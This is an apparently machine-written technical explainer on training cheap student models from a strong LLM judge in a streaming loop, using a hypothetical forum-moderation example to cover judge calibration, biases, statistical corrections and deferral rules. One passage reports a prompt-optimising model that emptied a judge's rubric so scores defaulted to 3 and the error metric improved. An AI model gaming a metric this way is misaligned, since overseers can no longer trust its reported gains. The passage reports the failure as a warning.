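# Training cheap models on a strong model's judgments: how the loop works and how it drifts

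## What the loop is, what its parts do and where it came from

Large language models can label, score and correct text well enough to replace human raters on some tasks, but running one on every case is expensive. A common way to cut the cost is to run the large model on a fraction of the cases and train a much cheaper model on its output, until the cheap model can handle most cases alone. The expensive model is the judge when it assesses cases or answers, and the teacher when it provides example answers. The cheap model is the student. The stream is the sequence of incoming cases, whose answers aren't known. The arrangement is a loop if training never stops and each new student works on the stream that will supply the next round of training examples.

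"Judge-as-teacher" is a description, not an established term. *Cache & Distil* (Ramírez, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) calls the arrangement neural caching, because the student works like a store of past answers that can also handle new questions. *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls it online cascade learning. The term "online distillation" is older and comes from computer vision.

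### The loop on a forum

A hypothetical forum receives 100,000 posts a day and has rules against spam and harassment. The judge costs 100 units per post and the student costs 1, so having the judge read everything would cost 10 million units a day. If the student reads every post and passes a tenth of them to the judge, the total is 1.1 million units, excluding retraining. The judge accounts for 1 million of that, so the total cost depends mostly on the share of posts that reach the judge.

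The student here is a small classifier. For each post, it computes a probability for each of three labels: allowed, spam or harassment. If the top probability is high enough, the student's label determines whether the post stays up or comes down. Otherwise the student defers, passing the post to the judge. The judge's decision, called its verdict, settles the post and also enters a store of training examples, which the engineers use to retrain the student each night. In the first days, before there is a useful student, the judge handles every post. A few trusted moderators also label a gold set, a sample of posts that the engineers use to measure the judge and the student but never to train the student.

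Ramírez and colleagues studied nearly this setup. They retrained the student after every 1,000 requests, each time from its original pretrained weights, with a fixed limit on calls to the teacher. They used human labels only to score the result, not to train the student or decide when to call the teacher.

Nie and colleagues tried a loop of this kind on real forum posts, from a set of 10,703 with human labels for hate speech. They placed two students, a logistic regression and a BERT language model with 110 million parameters, in front of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. With a limit of 507 calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the students came to handle about 90% of the posts. The whole system labelled 82.66% of posts correctly, slightly below the 83.34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. But the students learned only from GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, which were wrong for one post in six.

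### Three signals a judge can give

The best signal for the judge to return depends mostly on what the student produces. The simplest is a label for a case, such as "harassment" for a post. Labels suit students with only a few possible outputs, such as a classifier or a smaller judge that picks the better of two answers.

Suppose the forum also wants a small language model to write a note to each author whose post is removed. The teacher could write sample notes for the student to copy, but in use the student has to continue from its own half-written sentences, which will differ from the teacher's. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a method in which the student writes first. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in the student's text, the teacher then computes a probability for every possible next token, and training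 moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Training on the student's own outputs is called on-policy. It corrects the student at every token, which suits a writing task, provided that the student already writes tolerably and the teacher's token probabilities are accessible.

A judge can also just grade the finished note. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested a method in which the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10. The software averages the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, and rescales the result to between −1 and 1. Reinforcement learning then uses this number as a reward and makes high-scoring answers more likely. One number per note carries far less information than a correction at every token, but nobody has to write an example answer. A reward suits a writing student when good answers are easier to recognise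 than to write, or when many different answers would be acceptable.

Providers' terms also treat these students differently. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits specialised tools such as content categorization systems but not general-purpose chatbots, though its list of prohibited uses also includes using outputs as "training targets for models". OpenAI's 2025 services agreement forbids using output to develop competing models, apart from a "Permitted Exception".

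Distillation is training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher is a classifier labeling a post, the student can learn from either a hard label or a soft label. A hard label is only the teacher's top choice, such as "harassment". A soft label gives the teacher's probability for every category, such as harassment 0.70, allowed 0.28 and spam 0.02. The student also learns from the soft label that the post was fairly close to acceptable and nothing like spam.

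*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) added a way to make the small probabilities larger. A classifier turns a raw score z for each label into a probability. The method first divides every score by a temperature T, so the probability of label i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all labels. At T = 2, the example above becomes 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09. The student trains at the same raised temperature, then runs at T = 1.

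One of their experiments shows how much a small network can learn from those small probabilities. They trained one to recognise handwritten digits from a large network's soft labels, but left out every image of a 3. After they corrected a single number, the small network's general tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits. The benefit of soft labels can be much smaller when the teacher is a language model. Ramírez and colleagues found soft labels slightly better than hard ones on one of their four tasks and no better on the other three.

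### How the student shapes its own training data

In one-off distillation, engineers collect posts, have the judge label them, train a student and stop, so the training set is complete before the student exists. In the loop, the current student affects which posts go to the judge, and so which examples the next student learns from.

This helps as long as low confidence is a fair guide to error, because the expensive labels then go to the posts that the student handles badly. It doesn't catch mistakes the student makes with high confidence. Suppose an innocent phrase becomes an insult, and the student marks posts containing it as allowed with 99% probability. None of these posts reaches the judge, so no correction enters the store and retraining doesn't fix the mistake. An audit sample guards against this by having the judge or a human check posts picked at random, whatever the student's confidence.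 The algorithm of Nie and colleagues does something similar by sending any post straight to the large model with a small probability. However, this is meant to speed up learning, and the probability decays as the stream goes on, so it offers the least protection once the loop has been running for a long time.

Roboticists ran into a related problem earlier with imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert, such as a driver. If all the examples come from the expert's own driving, the car is near the middle of the road in nearly all of them, so the program never learns how to get back from the edge. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner with an error probability of ε per step in the situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. This is because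 one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on these labels together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. If the expert can recover quickly from a single wrong move, then after enough rounds the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T rather than T².

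Both Nie and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues build on this work, using the large model as the expert. The parallel is closest when the student generates text, because each word it writes changes the text it has to continue. A classifier's decision on a post affects whether the judge sees that post but has little effect on the next one. DAgger collects the expert's label for every situation the learner reaches, whereas the loop collects labels only for posts the student defers, so the audit sample has to provide labels for some of the others.

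The loop borrows its selection rules from active learning, which studies how to choose the unlabelled cases that are worth an annotator's time. Active learning usually pays humans for labels and aims for a good final model. In the loop, a call to the judge also settles the post at hand, so Ramírez and colleagues mainly measure online accuracy, which is how often the answer that went out was right, whichever model produced it. The rule with the best online accuracy may not produce the best final model. On their fact-checking task, the rule with the highest online accuracy (75.3%, averaged over budgets) produced the least accurate final student (67.8%) of the five rules whose final students they compared.

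### Agreement, and what changes in a stream

Plain accuracy misleads when one label dominates. The hate-speech data of Nie and colleagues contain about eight harmless posts for every hateful one, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 89% of the time, which is better than GPT-3.5 Turbo managed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, removes this advantage by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

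kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each flagged its usual share of posts at random. Suppose the judge and a moderator each flag 5% of the forum's posts and agree on 96% of all posts. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.58. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and the program that never flags also scores 0. Nie and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 83.28% of the hateful posts. Combined with its accuracy, this gives a kappa of about 0.44 with the human labels, assuming the test posts had the same share of hateful posts as the full set.

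A good kappa today doesn't guarantee a good one next month, because the stream changes. *Efficient Large Language Model Invocation over Dynamic Data-Streams* (Vlahos, 2024), a master's thesis on neural caching, distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the cases change but the right label for any given case does not, as when a new video game comes out and half the forum starts writing in its slang. Under label shift, the labels become more or less common but the cases within each label look the same as before, as when a campaign raises spam from 2% of posts to 10%. Under concept shift, the right label for the same case changes, as when the forum bans members from advertising their own work, which it used to allow.

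Any of these can cause drift, a growing gap between what the loop's outputs should be and what they are. New slang and a wave of spam leave the stored verdicts correct, and the judge may well handle both. The new advertising rule immediately makes some of the stored verdicts wrong, and the judge will keep applying the old rule until someone rewrites its instructions. Vlahos left this kind of change, called concept shift, out of the experiments, partly because both teacher and student might then need replacing.

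### A short history

Training a small model on a large one's outputs is older than today's language models. Hinton and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing that a single small model can learn what a large ensemble of models has learned. In Hinton and colleagues' own test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the soft labels of a larger network, which made 67. At this stage, this kind of training, called distillation, happened once, before a model was put to use.

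Mullapudi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Online Model Distillation for Efficient Video Inference*, turned distillation into a loop on live video. Their teacher was Mask R-CNN, a large network that outlines the objects in an image, and their student needed 91 times fewer operations per frame. The system ran the teacher every 8 to 64 frames and trained the student on its output. If the student matched the teacher closely enough within eight training steps on a frame, the system doubled the interval; otherwise, it halved it. Running time fell by a factor of 7 to 17. The student could be so small because it only had to work for the current scene, where finding people on a lawn may take little more than looking for green, but it had to keep learning as the scene changed. Hand-labelling all 1.6 million frames was impractical, so the team measured the student's accuracy against Mask R-CNN's own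 output. Their figures therefore don't show how often the teacher was right.

In late 2023, Ramírez and colleagues used a language model as the teacher. So did Stogiannidis, Vassos and colleagues (2023) in *Cache me if you Can*, where GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 taught a nearest-neighbour classifier or a small neural network to recognise customers' intentions and sentiment. This second group had in mind small firms that pay for every call to the model and whose customers keep sending similar messages. Online cascade learning followed in 2024.

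The use of AI verdicts as a reward developed separately, in the training of chat assistants. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model compare pairs of answers under a short list of written principles. They trained a second model to predict which answer would win and used its score as the reward. The AI verdicts replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues then tested the two sources of feedback head-to-head and found that human raters liked summaries from the model trained on AI feedback as often as those from the model trained on human feedback. They estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

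The same method of judging has since spread to the evaluation of models and to rewards based on written rubrics, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. The key questions, according to the review, are how well the model's preferences match human judgment and how their bias affects the model that learns from them.

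## Checking the judge before it teaches

A student trained on the judge's verdicts also learns the judge's mistakes, so the engineers should find out how often the judge is wrong, and on which posts, before training starts. They first write a rubric. Experts then label a sample of posts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the engineers measure how often the experts agree with one another. Next, the engineers compare the judge's verdicts with the experts' labels for each category of post. If the judge does badly, they revise its instructions and test the final version on posts they didn't use in the revision.

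### The rubric and what the judge gets to read

A rubric is the written standard that the experts and the judge both apply. The forum's rubric would define spam and harassment and settle borderline cases, such as a post that quotes an insult to complain about it. A rubric also sets the form of the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) distinguishes a judge that picks the better of two answers from one that scores a single answer. Scoring needs fewer calls, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, but the scores are likely to shift more if the judge model changes. The forum needs only a label for each post, though it might want scores for the notes to authors.

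Researchers disagree about how fine a scoring scale should be. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 marked answers out of 10. Compared with human scores, its marks fell into only three distinct groups (1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10), which favours a three-point scale. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends up to 100 points, because a coarse scale gives the same mark to answers that the judge would rank differently. When Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, its scores conflicted with its own head-to-head choices in 23.3% of cases. Taking a probability-weighted average over the finer scale cut this to 14.9%. These findings can both hold, since a judge can become more consistent with itself without drawing many distinctions that humans would recognise.

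A rubric doesn't help a judge that lacks the material it has to check against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, with and without that material. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark with a correct label for each claim, they scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty claims it caught and the share of sound claims it didn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so even the most expensive judge did worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

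The same team then had a model revise its answers using the judge's feedback. The task was to follow instructions with constraints that a program could check, and the model's first answers satisfied 84% of them. Feedback from a judge that had seen neither the task nor the constraints lowered this to 70%, and each further round lowered it again. The figure was 87% when the model was told to revise without feedback, and 90% when it was given an exact list of the failed constraints. Real judges usually see the user's request, so the team also tested a judge that had the request but not the constraints. Its feedback lowered the figure nearly as much. A judge that corrects the forum's notes to authors without having read the forum's policy on such notes is in much the same position, and its corrections would go into the student's training data.

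More context doesn't always help a judge. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source still caught 98% of the errors it caught with the whole source. When they added a correct reference summary to a news article, the judge became worse at assessing other summaries of the article and lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. For the forum, this suggests giving the judge the rules, the post and the message it replies to, and leaving out the rest of the thread unless a test shows that it helps.

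Worked examples in the prompt need checking as well, because their labels can skew the judge's verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, four examples and varied the balance of "Yes" and "No" among them. The judge marked a fixed set of answers to questions about videos. Human annotators had accepted 56.5% of these answers. The judge accepted about 55% with two examples of each kind, 86% with three "Yes" examples, and 58% with three "No" examples. A second dataset showed the same one-sided pattern. The size of the effect is uncertain, because only one set of examples had more "Yes" than "No" labels and it also had a different mix of question types, but balancing the examples takes no extra effort.

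### Building the gold set

The moderators who label the gold set should not see the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. Otherwise some will defer to a label they can see, and the judge will look better than it is. At least two moderators should label each post, because the judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with moderators more often than they agree with each other.

A judge can exceed this ceiling. If each moderator errs at random on 5% of posts, the two agree on 90.5%, while a perfect judge would agree with either one on 95%. But once the judge matches a moderator as often as a second moderator does, these labels can't show much about whether the judge or the moderator is better. Ahmad and colleagues' judge was well below that level. Their two blind annotators reached a kappa of 0.69 with each other, while the judge reached only 0.17 to 0.36 against the human consensus.

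Sometimes the experts hardly agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterward across all confidence levels, but agreement was 68% for preferences that the researcher then held with strong confidence.

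Filtering by confidence gives cleaner labels, but here it kept only 65 of 353 comparisons. A judge's score on the clear cases probably overstates how well it will do on the rest. The forum could keep disputed posts in a separate part of the gold set and report the judge's results on both parts, because the stream will include disputed posts too.

### Measuring the judge by category

Overall accuracy is misleading when most posts are acceptable, so the engineers split it into sensitivity, the share of rule-breaking posts that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable posts that it leaves alone. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports the equivalent figures for research proposals that experts had rated as sound or unsound. Llama-3.3-70B recognised all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, so a student trained on its judgments would learn to approve nearly everything.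 With a harsher prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected a quarter of the sound ones.

The forum should compute both numbers separately for spam and for harassment, and also for kinds of post that the judge might misclassify, such as sarcasm or posts in a minority language. This takes many labels, because if 8% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 400 contains about 32 violations, and perhaps ten of them are harassment. The engineers can add extra posts from the rare categories, as long as they weight each category by its real share of the stream when they compute overall figures.

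Several documented biases in judges are worth testing for. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists biases towards longer answers, confident answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own answers. Position bias is easy to detect, even without human labels, by swapping the two answers and asking again. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by as much as 25 percentage points.

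The prompt caused another bias in that experiment. It included the question that had led to each proposal, and the models gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered it, against the rubric's instructions. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, found that judges of code were lenient. They rewarded tidy names and descriptive comments and overlooked faults that would appear only when the code ran.

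### Revising the judge and testing it again

Once the engineers know where the judge fails, they can rewrite its instructions or have another model do so. Wahi had a second model rewrite the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, keeping whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. In an early prototype, the second model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software silently filled in a 3 every time. Since most reference ratings were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the empty rubric as its best version.

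Errors in the reference labels can do similar harm. In another of Wahi's systems, one corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. Over six rounds of rewriting the code judge's rubric, the gains eventually stopped, and the only reliable improvement came from constraining the order in which the judge wrote its output. Engineers had provided the reference ratings for 15 of the suite's 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match the engineers had rated the rest.

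Even when engineers revise the prompt in good faith, the judge will look more accurate than it is if they measure it on the posts they used for revising. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 200 posts, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 95%. By luck alone, the best-scoring prompt could look almost 3 points more accurate than it is. The final measurement therefore needs posts that nobody looked at while changing the prompt. If the engineers change the prompt again in response to the result, they need new posts for the next measurement.

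### From the judge's flags to the true rate

The measured error rates also let the forum correct the judge's totals. Treat spam and harassment as a single category, and suppose that the judge flags 12% of all posts, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The flagged posts consist of violations that it caught and acceptable posts that it flagged by mistake, so

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

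Solving for the true rate gives a standard correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the forum this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8.2%. Of 100,000 posts, roughly 8,200 break the rules. The judge catches 7,400 of these and misses 800. It also wrongly flags 4,600 acceptable posts, which make up more than a third of its flags. In total, it errs on 5.4% of posts.

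The forum judge overstates the violation rate by nearly half, yet its kappa with the truth is 0.70, which researchers often describe as substantial agreement. Arawjo warns that such a figure doesn't justify using a judge's raw scores. In simulations, statistical tests on raw scores produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. Collecting more verdicts from the forum judge would only make its wrong estimate of the violation rate look more certain.

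The correction depends on good estimates of the error rates, and specificity matters most because most posts are acceptable. If the specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the estimated true rate would fall from 8.2% to 7.1%, and at 96% it would rise to 9.3%. Changing the sensitivity by five points either way would move the estimate by only about half a point. The rates must also hold for new posts, so the forum has to keep measuring them after launch.

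### What agreement with the judge says about the student

If the student disagrees with the judge on 4% of posts, its real error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 9.4%.

With only two possible labels, whenever student and judge disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let e be the judge's error rate, d the rate of disagreement and x the share of posts on which they disagree and the student is right. The student avoids x of the judge's errors and adds d − x errors of its own, so

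student's error = e + d − 2x

If the student is right in every disagreement, x is 4% and the student's error is 5.4 − 4 = 1.4%. If it is wrong in every disagreement, x is 0 and its error is 5.4 + 4 = 9.4%. If disagreements are independent of the judge's errors, the judge is wrong in 5.4% of them, x is about 0.2% and the student's error is 9.0%. This is close to the worst case because the judge is usually right, so a random disagreement with it is usually a mistake.

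The formula also shows that the forum should buy labels for cases where the student and judge disagree. The student is more accurate than the judge if moderators, working blind, side with it in more than half of a random sample of these cases. If they side with it in 30%, x is 1.2% and the student's error is 7.0%. With three or more labels, the range is the same, but the student and judge can disagree and both be wrong, so the moderators have to record the right label rather than just choose between the two.

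### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

The forum never knows the judge's error rates exactly. Prediction-powered inference avoids having to estimate them separately. The moderators label a random sample of the stream, and the engineers use it to measure how far the judge's average is off:

estimate = judge's rate on the stream + (moderators' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

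Suppose the moderators find 43 violations in a sample of 500 posts (8.6%) and the judge flags 62 of the same posts (12.4%). If the judge's overall rate is 12%, the corrected estimate is 12 + (8.6 − 12.4), or 8.2%. A consistently harsh judge doesn't bias the estimate, because its harshness appears in both of its rates and cancels out.

A later version multiplies both of the judge's rates by a weight, which is small when the judge is poor. With the best weight and a very large stream, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times the variance from the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the moderators'. For the forum judge, ρ² is about 0.52, so 500 human labels with the judge give roughly the precision of 1,000 without it. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not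 report a corrected result from fewer than 15 human labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge's error rates in the calculation but limits the values they can take. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, uses both the small sample with human labels and the large set labeled only by the judge. It searches for the true rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together make the observed labels most probable, while keeping the sensitivity and false-positive rate each within a range that is plausible given the human labels. If the moderators found 33 violations and the judge caught 30 of them, the range for sensitivity would run from about 82% to 94%.

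These limits stop a small, unlucky sample from producing absurd error-rate estimates, but they add some bias when the real rate lies outside them. In the researchers' experiments, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the alternatives. It was up to about 30% lower when they grouped cases by the judge's confidence and estimated a separate error rate for each group, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

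However, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction method can more than halve the number of human labels needed. The basic case assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, humans label a random sample, and the judge's verdicts are free.

A judge that called every answer right would be correct exactly as often as the model it assesses. If the real judge is no more accurate than this, its "wrong" verdicts don't raise its accuracy, so at least half of them must be mistaken. ρ² is the product of two differences. The first is how much more often the judge passes right answers than wrong ones, which is at most 1. The second is the share of right answers among those it passes, minus the share among those it rejects. At least half of the rejected answers are right,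 so the second difference is at most one half, and so is ρ². The human labels are then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times their number.

A forum student with an error rate of 9.0% is still worse than its judge, so this limit doesn't yet apply. Even so, if the student's disagreements with the judge are independent of the judge's errors, ρ² for the student's accuracy is only 0.37. At that value, 500 human labels combined with the judge's labels estimate accuracy about as precisely as 800 human labels alone. The judge can't detect the mistakes that the student copied from it, so as the student catches up, the forum will depend more on its moderators to measure further progress.

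### Strong models that judge badly

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* reports that in 2023 GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That result doesn't carry over to every task. Baig and colleagues turned their researchers' clearest preferences into a test of 92 pairs of proposals. They estimated that experienced researchers would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

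The test is small, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way for each model. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The researchers spent about six minutes on each proposal in the first round, so their preferences are quick judgments, and one reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. Still, a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it would predict these experts' preferences.

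A much larger study also supports this. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who assessed AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Language-model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and instructing them to act as a scientist barely helped. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the human ratings outperformed the leading models by up to 27%. If the forum's judge keeps failing on some category, the moderators' labels may therefore be more useful for training a small specialised judge than for writing another prompt. The forum would need separate labels to test that judge.

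A judge can also be too weak relative to the model it assesses. Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, studied security tasks such as sorting phishing emails from harmless ones. They improved a model by letting it consult past corrections, but a judge of similar strength could not detect the improvement. When they used labels from a larger model in the same family, the measured gains correlated with gains measured against the correct labels. The team assumed that the larger model would usually be right when the two disagreed. That is a reasonable way to pick a candidate judge, but it doesn't replace a gold set, because two models from one family may well share mistakes.

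### Expert labels and later outcomes

So far the standard has been experts' labels, but some judgments can be checked against real outcomes, such as whether a software test passes or a forum moderator upholds an author's appeal. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used such outcomes to calibrate judges of AI-written code changes at Meta. A language model read cases where the judge's verdict didn't match the outcome and proposed revisions to the judge's prompt. It had to pair each new reason to reject a code change with a new reason to accept one, so that the judge didn't just become harsher. On 85 fresh tasks with test results, the judge's agreement with those results, corrected for chance, rose from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge caught 64% of the failures, up from 50%, and rejected fewer good changes.

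This judge could compare each change with a known correct solution. Without one, most failures could not be detected by reading the code. The team had a model read each change together with its outcome and set the case aside if nothing visible explained the result. The model set aside 12 of 13 failures and none of 72 successes. Human engineers did no better at spotting such failures. Of 25 that the model had set aside, two teams of reviewers missed 23 and 22. They also missed 10 of 11 failures in which the model, knowing the outcome, could identify a specific defect. The two teams agreed on 79% of tasks about which failures they had missed, but their labels would still have taught the judge that many broken changes were fine.

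Expert labels can show that a judge applies a standard as the experts do, but not that the experts notice what matters. Outcomes can reveal faults that nobody noticed, but they often have other causes. Engineers at Meta abandoned some changes because they were duplicates, or because a clean-up program had closed them. The filtering model set aside 60% of the changes that engineers had abandoned after review, compared with 5.5% of those they had accepted. It was worse at catching undeserved successes. When the team deliberately mislabelled 22 abandoned changes as accepted, the model kept 19 of them.

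The forum's outcomes would also be patchy. Appeals cover only removed posts, and reports from readers cover only posts that stayed up. Many authors never appeal. A moderator who sees the judge's verdict while deciding an appeal may just repeat it, which would make the judge look right. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this problem. Of their 43 recent test cases, 36 dated from before the judge's verdicts became part of the workflow, and the improvement was larger on those 36 than on the full set.

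For general rules like those against harassment, the moderators' reading of the policy is the standard, and appeals mainly help find posts to review again. For spam, a later outcome, such as a link proving to be a scam, may be better evidence than anyone's first impression. Both kinds of evidence go out of date. Recalibrating Meta's judge raised its agreement with the outcomes from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent code changes, but lowered it from 0.50 to −0.02 on 16 older ones, mostly from parts of the workflow that had since become rare.

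## Choosing which cases go to the judge and which the student answers

Once the judge is accurate enough to train the student, the engineers have to decide which posts to send to it. Each call to the judge provides a better answer now, at least on average, and a training label for later. Either benefit alone can justify the cost of a call. When a new kind of scam appears, the judge's label for the first example is useful even if the student classified it correctly. After the student has trained on a thousand such scams, another label barely improves it, so a call is worthwhile only if the student is likely to get that post wrong.

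Additional labels can quickly become less useful as a loop collects more of them. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a small model answered 69.4% of 1,065 test items correctly before training on any LLM labels, 74.3% after training on 143 and 86.9% after 2,818. The first 143 labels produced more than a quarter of the improvement, and the last 700 or so produced none. A new loop should therefore send many cases to the judge early on. Later, as long as the incoming cases stay much the same, the engineers can call the judge mainly where it would improve the answer.

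### The cost and accuracy of the whole system

The student reads every post. The judge reads the deferred posts and a random audit sample of the rest, so

cost per post = student's cost + deferral rate × judge's cost + audit rate × (1 − deferral rate) × judge's cost

If the forum's student defers 10% of posts and the judge audits 1% of the others, the average post takes 1 unit for the student, 10 for deferrals and 0.9 for audits, or 11.9 units instead of 100. Cutting the deferral rate by one percentage point would save about 1 unit per post, as much as the student itself uses.

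Leaving aside the few answers that audits correct, the accuracy of the system is

accuracy = (1 − deferral rate) × student's accuracy on the posts it keeps + deferral rate × judge's accuracy on the deferred posts

Suppose the student keeps 90% of the posts and is right on 95.5% of them, while the judge is right on 80% of the deferred posts, which are harder. The system's accuracy is then 0.9 × 95.5 + 0.1 × 80, or about 94.0%. The judge would have been right on 96.2% of the posts the student keeps, so the judge alone would score 94.6% overall. The forum therefore loses 0.7 points of accuracy on the posts the student keeps.

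Whether to defer a post to the judge should depend on how much better the judge would do than the student. If the student is right on 55% of sarcastic posts and the judge on 57%, deferring them all wastes money, however low the student's confidence is. Low confidence is a good reason to defer only if the judge does well on the posts that the student tends to get wrong.

Retraining also costs money. Nie and colleagues assumed that training on a case takes twice as much computation as answering it, and that the student trains once on each deferred case. Under these assumptions, if the student handles a share x of the stream, the loop saves money when the student's cost is less than x/(3 − 2x) times the judge's. This limit is a quarter of the judge's cost when the student handles half the stream, and three-quarters when it handles 90%. The forum's student costs a hundredth as much as the judge,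 far below either limit.

But a student that retrains from scratch goes over the same labels repeatedly. After a month the forum would have stored about 300,000 labels, and five passes over them at 2 units per label would use 3 million units a night, while the rest of the loop uses only 1.19 million a day. Since extra labels soon stop helping, the engineers could retrain on a sample of 20,000, which would use 200,000 units.

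Stogiannidis and colleagues put accuracy and cost on a single scale by subtracting a charge for calls to the judge:

discounted accuracy = accuracy − λ × share of cases sent to the judge

Here λ is the accuracy the operator would give up to avoid paying the judge for the entire stream. The forum's loop sends 10.9% of posts to the judge, counting audits. It scores better on this measure than the judge alone if λ is more than about 0.7 points.

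### Rules for picking posts

In their neural caching experiments, Ramírez and colleagues compared six rules for deciding whether to call the judge after the student has labelled a request. The judge was text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and the student was T5-base, a small pretrained language model. The tasks were recognising emotions, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, checking facts and answering multiple-choice science questions. The team first trained the student on 100 or 1,000 of the judge's labels, depending on the task, so that it wouldn't be useless at the start.

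The table gives online accuracy, averaged over the four tasks and a range of budgets.

| Rule | What goes to the judge | Student never retrained | Student retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cases picked at random | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Front-loading | Every case until the budget runs out | not tested | 74.5% |
| Coreset | Cases unlike any the judge has labelled | similar to random | 73.9% |
| Entropy | Cases where the student spreads its probability widely | similar to margin | 74.1% |
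| Committee | Cases where earlier students contradict the current one | 73.9% | 75.5% |
| Margin | Cases where the two likeliest labels are nearly tied | 74.8% | 75.7% |

The two columns don't show how much retraining helps, because the starting students and the budgets differed.

The margin is the log probability of the student's most likely label minus that of the runner-up. The judge should get the cases where the margin is small. In Ramírez and colleagues' analysis of the science questions, the judge had its greatest advantage over the student at low margins. However, they describe selecting examples with a "high margin", which would send the judge the easiest cases.

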